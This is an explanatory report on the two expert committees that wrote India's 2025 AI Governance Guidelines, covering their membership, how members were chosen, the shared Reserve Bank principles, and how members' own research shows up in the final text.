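# Who wrote India's AI governance guidelines: the members of the 2023–2025 subcommittee and the 2025 drafting committee

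## How did the two committees come about, and who sat on the first?

The India AI Governance Guidelines are the Indian government's non-binding national policy document on how to develop, use and oversee artificial intelligence. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) released them on 5 November 2025. They contain seven guiding principles, recommendations under six headings, an action plan, and practical advice for companies and regulators. Two expert panels wrote them. A subcommittee formed in November 2023 produced a draft, and a drafting committee formed in July 2025 produced the final text. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, chaired both.

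Four government bodies recur in this report. MeitY leads on technology regulation. The Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA), who was Ajay Kumar Sood in this period, advises the prime minister and the cabinet on science and technology. NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, wrote India's first national AI strategy in 2018. The IndiaAI Mission is a programme under MeitY that pays for computing power, datasets, training and start-ups. *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues* (2026), by Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, gives the Mission's budget as Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years, a little over $1.2 billion. Of that, Rs 20.46 crore, or about 0.2 per cent, goes to "Safe & Trusted AI", the part that covers governance frameworks.

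| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2023 | The government sets up an advisory group on AI regulation under the PSA |
| 9 November 2023 | The subcommittee on AI governance comes into being |
| 6 January 2025 | MeitY publishes the subcommittee's draft report for comment |
| 27 January 2025 | Original deadline for comments |
| 27 February 2025 | Extended deadline; the consultation closes |
| July 2025 | MeitY forms the drafting committee |
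| 5 November 2025 | MeitY releases the Guidelines |

The subcommittee had existed for almost fourteen months when its report appeared in January 2025. The government had done little to publicise its existence. When ministers answered questions in Parliament about AI regulation in July and December 2024, they described the advisory group but did not mention the subcommittee.

### The advisory group

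India had no settled position on AI regulation in 2023. That April, the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. At about the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that referred to regulating high-risk AI systems. In March 2024, the government issued an advisory telling companies to get official permission before deploying certain AI models, then withdrew and replaced it after sharp criticism. In *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (2024), Amlan Mohanty, who later joined the drafting committee, and Sahu attribute these shifts to competing views inside the government. One official told them that the March advisory resulted from another agency's influence and was not MeitY's own idea.

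The government asked the PSA's office to consult the ministries and offer "strategic guidance" on AI regulation. The ministries were divided, so an adviser outside them was a sensible choice, and this may be why the work began with the PSA's office rather than with MeitY alone.

The PSA chaired the resulting Advisory Group on AI for an India-specific regulatory framework. MeitY's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a written reply to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, sets out the group's mandate, which was to promote innovation and ensure "adequate guardrails" to protect ordinary citizens from misuse and harm. Its terms of reference included ethical guidelines suited to Indian conditions. The two MPs who put the question had also asked how the government was engaging with industry leaders, academic institutions and civil society organisations. Jitin Prasada, the junior minister,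 answered that the group had government officials, industry leaders and academics on it.

The senior minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave the upper house the same three categories that December, in MeitY's *Laws for Regulation of Use of AI* (2024), but neither minister named any members.

In April 2024, Mishra reported in the newspaper Business Standard (*Artificial intelligence framework on the anvil, brainstorming begins*) that the group included Nasscom and iSPIRT alongside ministries and academics. Nasscom is the main trade association of India's technology industry. iSPIRT is a volunteer-based think tank that promotes digital public infrastructure, meaning shared digital systems for things like identity and payments. Mishra did not identify the source, and Rediff (2024) carried the same account in almost the same words, so it adds little independent confirmation. Apart from the PSA, the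 only individual member on record is Ravindran. His research centre at IIT Madras, the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI), lists the seat in its *Advisory Activities*.

Accounts differ on when the advisory group began. MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* give only the year, 2023, in the annexure on the drafting committee's background. The US-India Strategic Partnership Forum (USISPF), a business group, gives 9 November 2023 in a briefing on the draft report. Every other account gives that date for the subcommittee, so USISPF probably confused the two groups. The same briefing puts the IndiaAI Mission's budget at almost 12 million US dollars, about a hundredth of the actual figure. MeitY also writes that the advisory group set up the subcommittee "after extensive deliberations", which is hard to reconcile with both starting on the same day.

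### Who created the subcommittee

The subcommittee was created on 9 November 2023, a date given by CeRAI, the Centre for Internet & Society (a research organisation that commented on the draft) and the Hindustan Times (2025). All three credit MeitY with creating it. But in Annexure 1 of the Guidelines, MeitY itself states that the PSA's group set it up, and a few lines later calls it a body "set up by the PSA".

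Those three are not fully independent. CeRAI and the Centre for Internet & Society describe the panel's task in nearly identical sentences, which suggests a common, perhaps official, source. CeRAI's version is still somewhat credible because CeRAI's head chaired the panel, but CeRAI also lists the chairmanship under his work for the PSA's office.

Before the subcommittee published its draft, Mohanty and Sahu described the subcommittee as "convened by MeitY and reporting to the PSA", which fits both versions. Most likely, the advisory group decided to have a subcommittee and the ministry issued the order. If so, either office could have picked the members.

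The second committee's origin is clear. MeitY says in the Guidelines that it set up the drafting committee in July 2025, and the government's Press Information Bureau (PIB) repeats this in a later explainer.

### Who sat on it

Ravindran's chairmanship is the best-documented fact about the subcommittee's membership. CeRAI lists him as chairman, and the Hindustan Times and USISPF both name him as the subcommittee's head.

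The only evidence for any other member is one sentence in Annexure 1, written two years after the panel began work, in which MeitY said that the panel "included" Ravindran, Debjani Ghosh and Sharad Sharma. Ghosh was by then a distinguished fellow at NITI Aayog. Sharma co-founded iSPIRT, one of the two organisations that Mishra had placed on the advisory group. The list may be incomplete, since MeitY wrote "included" and did not give the total number of members.

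IndiaAI's page on the January 2025 report describes how the subcommittee came about and what it did, without naming anyone. The ministers' replies of 2024 do not mention the subcommittee, and the Hindustan Times story on the draft named only the chairman. Three members are therefore certain, but the size of the subcommittee is unclear.

All three later sat on the eleven-member drafting committee, but nothing indicates that its other eight members had served on the subcommittee. The later list therefore can't be used to fill in the subcommittee's missing names. MeitY formed the drafting committee some twenty months after the subcommittee and gave it the separate job of working through public comments.

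### From draft to final text

The subcommittee had a draft report by October 2024, when the Hindustan Times reported its contents. Mohanty and Sahu noted in November that the report existed but had not been published. MeitY published it on 6 January 2025, according to most accounts. USISPF gives 7 January, and the Hindustan Times reported that it came out on a Tuesday, which also points to the 7th. The one-day gap could be the time it took reporters to notice the report.

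In the draft, the subcommittee proposed a permanent group to coordinate AI policy across ministries and regulators, with some members from outside government. The PSA could head the group, and a technical secretariat inside MeitY would support it, so both offices behind the subcommittee would have had a place in the new structure. The secretariat would run a database of AI incidents, with reporting mandatory for public bodies and voluntary for private companies. It would also seek voluntary commitments from industry, such as regular transparency reports and outside review of AI systems.

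The public at first had three weeks to respond. Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report* gave the deadline as 27 January, but MeitY later extended it to 27 February, the closing date IndiaAI lists.

The government has given different figures for the number of responses. On 19 March 2025, three weeks after the consultation closed, Prasada told the Lok Sabha that the government had received more than 100 suggestions, according to Storyboard18's *Public consultation on AI Governance Guidelines Development completed*. In the Guidelines, MeitY reports more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals.

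"More than 100" would be a strange way to report 2,500, even though it is literally true. Late arrivals can hardly account for the difference, since the window had already closed. Counting suggestions in one figure and submissions in the other doesn't explain much either, because one submission usually contains several suggestions, so the number of suggestions should be larger. MeitY does not explain the discrepancy in the annexure. The 2,500 figure is better to cite because it is later and more formal, but the ministry does not break it down by type of respondent.

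The drafting committee took about four months. MeitY had asked it to review the comments, the literature, India's laws and developments abroad, and to write suitable guidelines. Sejal Sharma (2025) reported in *AI regulatory roadmap unveiled* that the committee submitted its text to MeitY on 5 November 2025. The ministry issued it the same day, according to *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Khaitan & Co.

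### The terms of reference

Annexure 1 contains five terms of reference, which MeitY attributes to both panels:

1. Recommend a governance framework that promotes innovation and the adoption of AI while it mitigates risks to individuals and society. The panels had to pursue both aims at once, and the wording leaves open whether the framework should include a new law. The drafting committee decided that India does not need a separate AI law at this stage.
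2. Give a rationale for India's approach that rests on local factors. Copying the European Union's AI Act, or any other foreign model, would not have met this term without an argument from Indian conditions. The drafting committee pointed to India's pool of technical talent, to the promise of multilingual and voice-based services, and to the limited capacity of Indian regulators.
3. Create a foundation of trust, so that AI supports the long-term growth, resilience and sustainability of India's digital ecosystem. Trust figures here as a condition for growth. The first of the seven principles in the final text has the same logic: without trust, innovation and adoption will stagnate.
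4. Provide practical guidelines for industry, with the stated purpose of making it easier to do business and helping Indian firms compete globally. In the final text these include complying with Indian law, publishing transparency reports and giving users a way to complain.
5. Provide guiding principles for sectoral agencies and regulators, so that they can make informed decisions in their own fields. The Reserve Bank of India, for example, would go on supervising how banks use AI. This term leans towards governing particular uses of AI through existing regulators, which is the course the drafting committee took.

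Commercial aims are prominent in this list. The fourth term makes the competitiveness of Indian firms a goal, but none of the five mentions individual rights or remedies for people harmed by AI systems. Only the first term mentions individuals, as people exposed to risk. A panel could address rights and remedies under that term, and the drafting committee did recommend grievance mechanisms, but its instructions did not require this. Prasada's account of the advisory group's mandate included both innovation and the protection of citizens, but did not mention business conditions.

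The subcommittee may not have worked from exactly these five terms in 2023. CeRAI and the Centre for Internet & Society describe its original task as analysing gaps and recommending a comprehensive framework for AI governance. Much of the January 2025 report is a gap analysis, which identifies where existing laws fail to cover AI, but the five terms do not include one. The fourth and fifth terms closely match the last part of the final Guidelines, including its division between industry and regulators. MeitY may have written the list, or at least edited it, once it was clear what the final document would contain. The list is therefore better evidence of what the ministry wanted in 2025 than of the subcommittee's instructions in 2023.

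## Who sat on the committee that wrote the final text?

Eleven people sat on the drafting committee, and MeitY named all of them in Annexure 1 of the Guidelines.

| Member | Affiliation in Annexure 1 | Role | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balaraman Ravindran | Professor, IIT Madras | Chairman | Machine learning, responsible AI |
| Abhishek Singh | Additional Secretary, MeitY | Member | Administration |
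| Debjani Ghosh | Distinguished Fellow, NITI Aayog | Member | Technology industry and policy |
| Kalika Bali | Adviser, Safe and Trusted AI, IndiaAI | Member | Language technology |
| Rahul Matthan | Partner, Trilegal | Member | Technology law |
| Amlan Mohanty | Non-Resident Fellow, NITI Aayog | Member | AI policy research |
| Sharad Sharma | Co-founder, iSPIRT | Member | Digital public infrastructure |
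| Kavita Bhatia | Scientist G, MeitY; Chief Operating Officer, IndiaAI | Member | Administration, standards |
| Abhishek Aggarwal | Scientist D, MeitY | Member | Administration |
| Avinash Agarwal | Deputy Director General (International Relations), Department of Telecommunications | Member | Telecom standards |
| Shreeppriya Gopalakrishnan | Deputy General Manager, IndiaAI | Member | Administration |

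Besides the chairman and seven ordinary members, the annexure lists an invitee member, a member convenor and a lead writer, but who held those three roles is unconfirmed. An invitee usually attends a government committee without being a full member. A convenor calls the meetings and handles the paperwork, and is usually an official from the ministry that set the committee up, so the most likely convenor is one of the MeitY officials.

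The lead writer probably chose much of the wording, and there is some evidence that this was Mohanty. CeRAI's *Amlan Mohanty*, a profile on the website of Ravindran's research centre, lists the Guidelines among Mohanty's publications and credits only Ravindran and Mohanty. This doesn't prove that Mohanty was the lead writer, because Mohanty is an associate research fellow at CeRAI, and a research centre listing its own people's work might well leave out the other nine members.

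### The members from outside the ministries

Ravindran brought expertise in machine learning and responsible AI, and long experience on government committees. He had chaired a task force on cybersecurity for AI that an earlier PSA, K. VijayRaghavan, started. CeRAI also lists him on MeitY's committee on deepfakes, a responsible AI committee in the state of Telangana and a Dutch-backed global commission on military AI. After the Guidelines came out, he co-chaired the safe and trusted AI working group at the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 and then joined a UN scientific panel on AI, according to *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a podcast Nidhi Singh hosted for the think tank Carnegie India.

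Bali was the other AI researcher. Microsoft Research's *Kalika Bali* describes more than two decades of work on language and speech technology, especially for languages with little digital text or recorded speech to train on. She also studies gender bias in technology. At the February 2026 summit, she argued that Western AI models largely miss caste because their training data come from societies with other divisions, according to Outlook Business' *In India, Caste Not Race Is the Primary Social Reality*. Such knowledge is useful to a committee that had to use local factors to justify an Indian approach.

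Matthan is a technology lawyer and partner at Trilegal, an Indian commercial law firm. He also writes for the newspaper Mint, where he gave his own account of the committee a week after the release. Matthan (2025), in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation*, stressed that the document contains the committee's recommendations and that the government still has to review them and decide which to carry out.

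Mohanty is a lawyer too, though his work has mostly been in policy. He was at Google from 2018 to 2022, according to CIO Insider's *Anthropic Appoints Amlan Mohanty as India Policy Head* (2026). Carnegie India's *Amlan Mohanty* says he led Google's public policy and government affairs in India, including on privacy and responsible AI, before leading AI policy work at Carnegie India. He and Sahu wrote their 2024 study of what government, industry and civil society wanted from AI regulation there. His 2025 paper for CeRAI, *Making AI Self-Regulation Work*, covers voluntary measures by companies.

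Ghosh came to the committee from NITI Aayog, but she is also a former president of the trade association Nasscom, so she knew Indian technology companies' policy concerns first-hand. She, Ravindran and Sharma had also worked on the January 2025 report.

Sharma's field is digital public infrastructure. India's best-known examples are Aadhaar, the national identity system, and UPI, the payments system. The field is closely related to the techno-legal approach, in which designers build legal requirements into a technical system so that it helps enforce them.

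### The officials

Singh was the most senior official on the committee. As an additional secretary, he ranked just below the secretary who heads his ministry's civil service. According to MeitY's press release on the launch (2025), he was also chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission and director general of the National Informatics Centre, which runs much of the government's computing. He controlled a budget and a staff, so he could act on the committee's advice.

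Bhatia ran the Mission's operations under him. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), both were present in January 2025 when Vaishnaw announced that the Mission had secured access to more than 18,000 GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *LITD 30-Artificial Intelligence Sectional Committee* also lists Bhatia as chair of the national committee that develops India's AI standards and contributes to international ones. Its members include Nasscom's AI arm and companies such as Philips India.

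Aggarwal was the most junior of the three MeitY officials. He was a Scientist D, a middle grade in the ministry's technical service, several steps below Bhatia's grade of Scientist G. He may have done much of the committee's staff work, but MeitY does not describe his duties in the annexure or the press release.

Gopalakrishnan worked for the IndiaAI Mission as a deputy general manager. Little about her earlier work is public. CeRAI's *IndiaAI Impact Summit 2026*, the programme for an event linked to the summit, lists her as moderator of a session on putting the Guidelines into practice. The proposed panellists came from universities, research groups and companies, including Microsoft and Anthropic. She seems to have stayed involved with the Guidelines after helping to produce them.

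Agarwal was the only official from another ministry, and he brought the most specialised knowledge of the five. Several research papers on AI standards carry his name and department and are very probably his, though none gives his exact job title. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2024) makes recommendations on reporting AI incidents. At the time, he was at the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the telecom department's standards body, which has issued a voluntary standard for rating the fairness of AI systems and drafted another for databases of AI incidents.

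His papers are about the gap between a legal duty and a test that an engineer can run. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, divide the problem into five layers:

1. Laws, regulations and policies set a general requirement, for example that AI systems must be fair.
2. Standards define what fairness means in enough detail to check.
3. Assessment procedures lay down how to carry out the check, so that two assessors would do it in the same way.
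4. Tools and metrics let assessors take the measurements.
5. Certification confirms that a given system has passed.

Governments are responsible for the first layer, standards bodies for the next two, researchers and industry for the fourth, and developers and auditors for the last. Agarwal and Nene argue that a law such as the EU's AI Act may require a fairness assessment without specifying the methods and benchmarks. They applied the framework to fairness, which already had a lot of research and regulation, and to incident reporting, which had very little. Most countries lacked a legal duty to report incidents, an agreed way to classify them and a standard procedure.

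Two related papers from 2025 apply these ideas to Indian telecoms. In *Enhancements for Developing a Comprehensive AI Fairness Assessment Standard*, Agarwal and his co-authors recommend extending the fairness standard to images, unstructured text and generative AI. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* proposes that a designated agency classify AI incidents in the sector. It also proposes adding AI checks to the mandatory testing of telecom equipment, so that network components would have to meet fairness, robustness and security criteria before deployment.

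### Two descriptions of Kalika Bali

On the day it released the Guidelines, MeitY described Bali in the press release as a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research India. In Annexure 1, it described her as an adviser to IndiaAI on safe and trusted AI and did not mention Microsoft.

Both descriptions can be true, because a company researcher can advise a government programme part-time. She probably kept her job at Microsoft while she served on the committee, since her Microsoft Research profile does not mention IndiaAI and Outlook Business still described her as a Microsoft researcher in February 2026. The ministry may have used her IndiaAI title in the annexure because she served in that capacity, but it did not explain the difference.

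The annexure should have named Bali's employer, because Microsoft is the only technology company in either list. Someone who read only the Guidelines would find no technology company employee among the eleven. Microsoft sells AI products in India, so it has a commercial interest in how the country governs them. That interest does not mean Bali acted for the company, and her published work is mostly about communities that technology companies have served badly.

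The label also affects how well the committee fits Khaitan & Co's description of its members as representing government, academia and industry. Going by the press release, Bali is the obvious industry member. Under the annexure's label, "industry" would have to mean Trilegal, a law firm, or iSPIRT, a volunteer think tank.

### Counting the seats

Counting each person once, with Bali as a Microsoft researcher, gives this result:

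| Affiliation | Seats | Members |
|---|---|---|
| MeitY | 3 | Singh, Bhatia, Aggarwal |
| NITI Aayog fellows | 2 | Ghosh, Mohanty |
| IndiaAI | 1 | Gopalakrishnan |
| Department of Telecommunications | 1 | Agarwal |
| Academia | 1 | Ravindran |
| Law firm | 1 | Matthan |
| iSPIRT | 1 | Sharma |
| Industry research | 1 | Bali |

Serving officials held five seats, one short of a majority. The result changes once Bali or the NITI Aayog fellows count as government:

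| Who counts as government | Government | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| Serving officials only | 5 | 6 |
| Officials and Bali | 6 | 5 |
| Officials and both NITI Aayog fellows | 7 | 4 |
| Officials, both fellows and Bali | 8 | 3 |

Only Ravindran, Matthan and Sharma are outsiders on all these counts. Ravindran is a professor at an IIT, which is publicly funded, but that does not make him a government official.

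The two fellows need not be counted the same way. Mohanty's fellowship was non-resident. His undated profile, *Hi I’m Amlan*, lists his own practice, Qualia Consulting, and a senior adviser's post at the consultancy Flint Global alongside his fellowships at NITI Aayog, Carnegie India and CeRAI. With this other work, it is hard to call him a government member. Ghosh has a stronger claim, because her title does not include "non-resident" and MeitY gave no other affiliation for her. Counting Ghosh as government, and Mohanty and Bali as outsiders, gives six government seats and five outside ones. This is probably the fairest single count, but it depends on how far Ghosh's fellowship made her part of the government, which is unclear from her title alone.

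Counting one seat for IndiaAI also understates its presence on the committee. Singh and Bhatia ran the Mission while holding their ministry posts, and Bali advised it, so four of the eleven members had a role there, including the holder of that seat. Aggarwal worked for its parent ministry. Matthan described a process in which a committee recommends and the government then decides. These officials were on both sides of that process, since the people running the government's main AI programme had helped write the advice that the government was to review.

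Few other parts of the government were represented on the committee. The Guidelines give the home and foreign ministries a role in carrying out the framework, along with the regulators for banking, securities, telecoms and competition. None of these bodies had a member on the committee, although its approach relies on existing regulators to enforce the rules in their own sectors. The PSA's office had no member either, although Sood wrote the preface. The standards bodies had stronger links to the committee, through Bhatia's chairmanship and Agarwal's time at the Telecommunication Engineering Centre.

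Industry's share also depends on how members are classified. According to the annexure's labels, no member worked for a technology company, but according to the press release, one did. Counting past jobs adds Ghosh, who worked for Nasscom, and Mohanty, who worked for Google, making three. Sharma would be a fourth if iSPIRT counts as an industry body, and there is a case for that because its name stands for Indian Software Product Industry Round Table. Including commercial lawyers would make Matthan a fifth, but that stretches the category a long way, because a law firm partner has many kinds of client.

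Most of the disagreement is over how to classify Ghosh, Mohanty and Bali, who each had a government title and a present or past position in the technology industry. Counting them as government members gives the government eight seats, while counting them as industry members gives industry between three and five. Neither count means much unless the person counting explains where those three belong.

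In April 2026, five months after the release, Mohanty returned to industry as head of policy and external affairs in India for Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, according to CIO Insider. Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*, gives the same post and month. The appointment came too late to count as an affiliation during the drafting, and there is no evidence that he was discussing it with the company in 2025.

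## How were the members chosen, and does their influence show in the text?

The government has explained why it set up a second committee, but not how it chose the members. According to MeitY's press release, Singh said at the launch that AI was evolving rapidly and that the second committee's job was to review the public comments and refine the text. He did not say why the ministry gave this job to a new committee instead of the existing subcommittee.

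No appointment order, selection criteria or conflict-of-interest rules for either panel appear to be public. Annexure 1 of the Guidelines lists the drafting committee's members and terms of reference, but includes no reasons for choosing them and no declaration of interests. The members do not seem to have discussed their appointments in public. Matthan's column in Mint comes closest, but it covers the committee's recommendations.

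MeitY has published orders of this kind for later bodies. The memorandum *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* sets out the make-up and duties of an expert committee that the Guidelines had recommended. A similar order for the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG), the inter-ministerial body that TPEC advises, lists the members by office, such as the chief economic adviser, and records the minister's approval. The TPEC memorandum has a file number from 2023, the year the subcommittee began work, so the ministry may keep the earlier panels' orders in the same file. Those orders would at least show who approved the members, though they might not give reasons.

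MeitY seems to have chosen the drafting committee's outside members as individuals, since it did not say that any of them represented an organisation. Other Indian panels have chosen members to represent institutions. According to CeRAI, MeitY's committee on deepfakes, for which a court gave the government a week to nominate members, has representatives from the ministry's cyber security and cyber law divisions, the national cybercrime centre, a university and the Data Security Council of India, an industry body.

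Any explanation of the committee's balance is therefore inference, but the most likely one is that MeitY chose people it already knew. Five of the eleven had sat on the subcommittee or on a Reserve Bank committee on AI. Four more worked for MeitY or the IndiaAI Mission, or advised the Mission. Mohanty had published a paper with the chairman's research centre in April 2025, three months before the committee began. That leaves only Agarwal, who had written about AI standards and incident reporting.

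The drafting committee recommended that TPEC include experts in frontier technology, machine learning, law and policy, public administration and national security. The committee's own members covered all of these fields except national security, which hints that the ministry may have wanted similar expertise when it chose them. But the members wrote the list after they were appointed, so they may simply have described a committee like their own.

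### The Reserve Bank committee and the seven sutras

The clearest case of members bringing their own work into the Guidelines is the seven principles, or sutras, a Sanskrit word for short rules. They come from a committee that India's central bank set up to write a framework for AI in finance, known as FREE-AI. The Reserve Bank of India's *Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement (FREE) of Artificial Intelligence(AI)* (2024), the announcement of 26 December 2024, names eight members. Four of them, Ravindran, Ghosh, Singh and Matthan, later sat on the drafting committee. The other four were the chairman (Pushpak Bhattacharyya of IIT Bombay), a Reserve Bank official, and executives from HDFC Bank and Microsoft India.

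The Reserve Bank gave no selection criteria either, but it named its committee members before they started work. It also described Ghosh more fully than MeitY did, mentioning her Nasscom presidency and her post as an independent director of the Reserve Bank's innovation hub.

The FREE-AI committee's report came out in August 2025, a month after MeitY had formed the drafting committee. The drafting committee adopted its principles with small changes to make them apply outside finance:

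1. Trust is the Foundation
2. People First
3. Innovation over Restraint
4. Fairness and Equity
5. Accountability
6. Understandable by Design
7. Safety, Resilience and Sustainability

Matthan writes that the committee agreed on this unanimously. Four of the eleven members had helped write the principles, but the other seven also agreed, which suggests that the principles had some wider appeal. Unanimity is weak evidence, though, because few people would object to fairness or accountability as a general aim. The Guidelines credit the Reserve Bank's committee but do not mention the shared members, although Matthan did mention that he served on both committees.

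The subcommittee had already proposed a different list of principles. According to the Independent Directors Databank (2025), it included transparency, accountability, safety and reliability, privacy and security, fairness, and human-centred values. Most have a close counterpart among the sutras. Privacy has no sutra of its own, but the committee covers it under data protection and technical tools.

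Innovation over Restraint marks a bigger change because it ranks one aim above another. Under this principle, policymakers should prefer responsible innovation to caution when all other things are equal. Read strictly, this is only a tie-breaker, so it does not apply where there is good evidence of serious harm. In practice, its effect depends heavily on who decides whether other things are equal. Matthan was glad to see the "pro-innovation tilt" of the seven principles become the hallmark of the Indian approach.

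The switch may also have been a response to the public consultation. Dhirubhai Ambani University and RegHorizon, in *DAU RegHorizon Comment on Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), criticised the draft for adopting standards from the Global North and asked for principles tailored to India. Using principles from India's own central bank would have been a convenient way to address this criticism, and it also suited the committee's instruction to base its case on local factors. But this was one of more than 2,500 submissions, and MeitY has not linked any change to a particular comment. The sutras also differ little in content from the international principles they replaced.

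The drafting committee did not adopt everything its members had supported at the Reserve Bank. The bank's FREE-AI report called for a "tolerant" stance towards a financial firm's first or one-off AI failure. The committee noted the idea but left enforcement strategy to each regulator and stressed that the rule of law is paramount.

### References to the members' own work

Of the 51 numbered references in the Guidelines, nine are to work that members wrote or co-wrote, one is to a newspaper article about Mohanty's views, and one is to an explainer from Sharma's organisation, iSPIRT. Together, these eleven make up just over a fifth of the references. Including the three references to the FREE-AI report would bring the count to fourteen.

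| Subject in the Guidelines | References | Whose work |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data and computing power | 1 | Mohanty |
| Digital public infrastructure | 1 | Matthan, with two co-authors |
| Risk framework for India | 2 | Mohanty and Sahu; newspaper article about Mohanty |
| Incident reporting | 2 | Ravindran, with a co-author; Agarwal and Nene |
| Voluntary measures and accountability | 2 | Mohanty (one paper, cited twice) |
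| Techno-legal approach | 2 | Matthan; iSPIRT |
| Roles of different institutions | 1 | Agarwal and Nene |

These references are concentrated in the section on risk mitigation, where they make up seven of the thirteen. The section on policy and regulation, which covers copyright, data protection and liability, has seventeen references, and only one, to the FREE-AI report, belongs to this group. The members' published work therefore had a large visible role in the proposals for managing risk without new laws, but a small one in the legal analysis. The document does not cite Bali's research on Indian languages, even though the committee presents multilingual AI as one of India's strengths.

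Three of the eleven items date from the months around the drafting. An article about Mohanty in which he called for an Indian risk framework appeared on 22 July 2025, the month MeitY formed the committee. iSPIRT published its explainer on techno-legal regulation on 3 September, while the committee was at work. A paper by Ravindran, the committee's chairman, and Geetha Raju on an incident reporting framework for India is dated August 2025 and marked "publication awaited", so the committee was relying on work that readers could not yet look up.

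A reference can be a courtesy, so overlap in content is better evidence of influence. The overlap is strongest with Mohanty's 2025 paper on self-regulation, and it shows in three places:

- **Types of risk.** Mohanty lists malicious use, algorithmic discrimination, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. The committee has the same five in the same order, with transparency failures added after discrimination.
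- **Incentives for companies.** Mohanty proposes financial, regulatory, technical and reputational incentives to take up voluntary measures. The committee recommends the same four kinds, and both give access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products under relaxed rules, as an example.
- **Ways to hold companies to voluntary promises.** Mohanty suggests transparency reports, updated company policies, self-certification and monitoring by industry peers. All four are among the committee's six mechanisms. The other two are hearings by regulators or parliamentary committees, and techno-legal measures.

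Some of these terms, such as "malicious use" and "systemic risk", are common headings in research on AI risk. But chance is unlikely to explain the same five risks appearing in the same order, and the committee cites the paper for its accountability mechanisms. Krishnan (2025), in *India charts its own course on AI regulation*, a report for the German broadcaster DW, calls Mohanty "one of the lead authors" of the Guidelines. This is consistent with the overlap, but the plural doesn't establish who held the post of lead writer.

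The committee also left out or rejected some of Mohanty's ideas. The final text omits his proposals to make voluntary commitments a condition of public contracts and IndiaAI funding, and to explore industry-run self-regulatory organisations. He had also argued that self-regulation is a complete approach in itself and should not be treated as a precursor to binding rules. The committee took nearly the opposite position, that some voluntary measures may become mandatory as the industry matures and that regulators would then enforce them.

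### What changed between the draft and the final text

Several ideas that match members' interests were in the January 2025 report, before MeitY formed the drafting committee.

| Subject | January 2025 report | Final Guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Drawn largely from international sources | Seven sutras from the Reserve Bank's committee |
| Techno-legal approach | Included | Included, with a worked example and its limits |
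| Voluntary commitments | Included | Included, with incentives and accountability mechanisms |
| AI incident reporting | Mandatory for public bodies, voluntary for companies | Encouraged for all, without the threat of penalties |
| Coordinating body | Permanent, with some members from outside government | Permanent, made up of public bodies, with outside experts on a separate committee |

According to Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines*, the draft's recommendations drew largely on the 2019 AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The Internet Governance Project, in *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), adds that the subcommittee aimed to align its work with NITI Aayog and Nasscom. Some of the OECD's influence remained after the principles changed, since the final text uses the OECD's definition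 of an AI incident.

The subcommittee had also proposed adding "appropriate technology layers" to legal regulation, so the techno-legal approach predates the second panel. Sharma could still have influenced it, since he sat on both panels and Mishra had reported that iSPIRT was part of the advisory group above the first. If he did introduce the idea, he probably did so in 2023 or 2024, but the subcommittee's records are too thin to check this.

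The final text describes in more detail how the approach would work. Its main example is the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), an Indian system first used in finance. In DEPA, a digital token carries a person's permission to share particular data, and the system shares data based on that token. The version for AI would apply the same idea to training data, so that an auditor could see how a developer had used personal information.

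The committee was fairly careful about DEPA. It noted that privacy technology can make a model perform worse on some benchmarks, and that controls on training data do little to affect how people use the finished model. It therefore asked for bias audits, transparency frameworks and rules for high-risk sectors alongside DEPA. The Internet Governance Project had similarly criticized the draft in February 2025, warning that tools such as watermarks and platform labels might not be enough to deal with bias, misuse and gaps in accountability. The committee may have responded to comments like this one, although it does not say so.

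Voluntary commitments have a similar history. The subcommittee recommended them in January 2025, and Mohanty cited that recommendation in his paper three months later. He seems to have supplied much of the detail on how to make them work, though he did not introduce the idea.

The changes to incident reporting and the coordinating body are harder to trace to any member. Agarwal and Ravindran had both written about incident reporting, but that does not explain why the committee dropped the requirement for public bodies to report. Moving outside experts from the coordinating body to an advisory one reduced the formal power of people like the committee's own outside members, which would be surprising if those members were mainly trying to extend their influence.

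*MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (AZB & Partners, 2025) describes the final text as building on the draft and putting its recommendations into operation. This description is fair except for the principles, because the committee replaced the draft's list.

### A small circle, or the obvious specialists?

This evidence can be read as showing that a small circle wrote its own views into national policy. The same people moved between panels, adopted principles that some of them had helped write, and cited one another's work. The references on voluntary measures support this reading best. The committee cites only Mohanty's paper, twice, and an article on the voluntary commitments of leading American AI companies. It admits that voluntary measures are not legally enforceable, but it does not cite any sceptics, although Mohanty reports that civil society organisations doubt whether self-regulation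 works.

The other reading is that MeitY appointed specialists, who then cited the relevant work, some of which was inevitably their own. This is most convincing for incident reporting, where there was very little research or regulation to draw on. Leaving out a member's work because they sat on the committee would have made the text worse. The number of references doesn't show which reading is right, because a closed circle and a group of specialists would both cite themselves often.

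The ministry's earlier position is more informative. Mohanty and Sahu, who interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers and other experts for their November 2024 study, found the government divided. MeitY favoured a "light touch approach", but a member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had called for "proactive regulatory intervention", and an AI policy official said that MeitY was not doing enough about the risks. Even so, Mohanty and Sahu found broad agreement across government, industry and civil society that India did not need a comprehensive AI law for the time being. A senior MeitY official had also said publicly that the government was looking at regulating the applications of AI and not the technology itself. The drafting committee later recommended both holding off on a comprehensive law and regulating applications rather than the technology.

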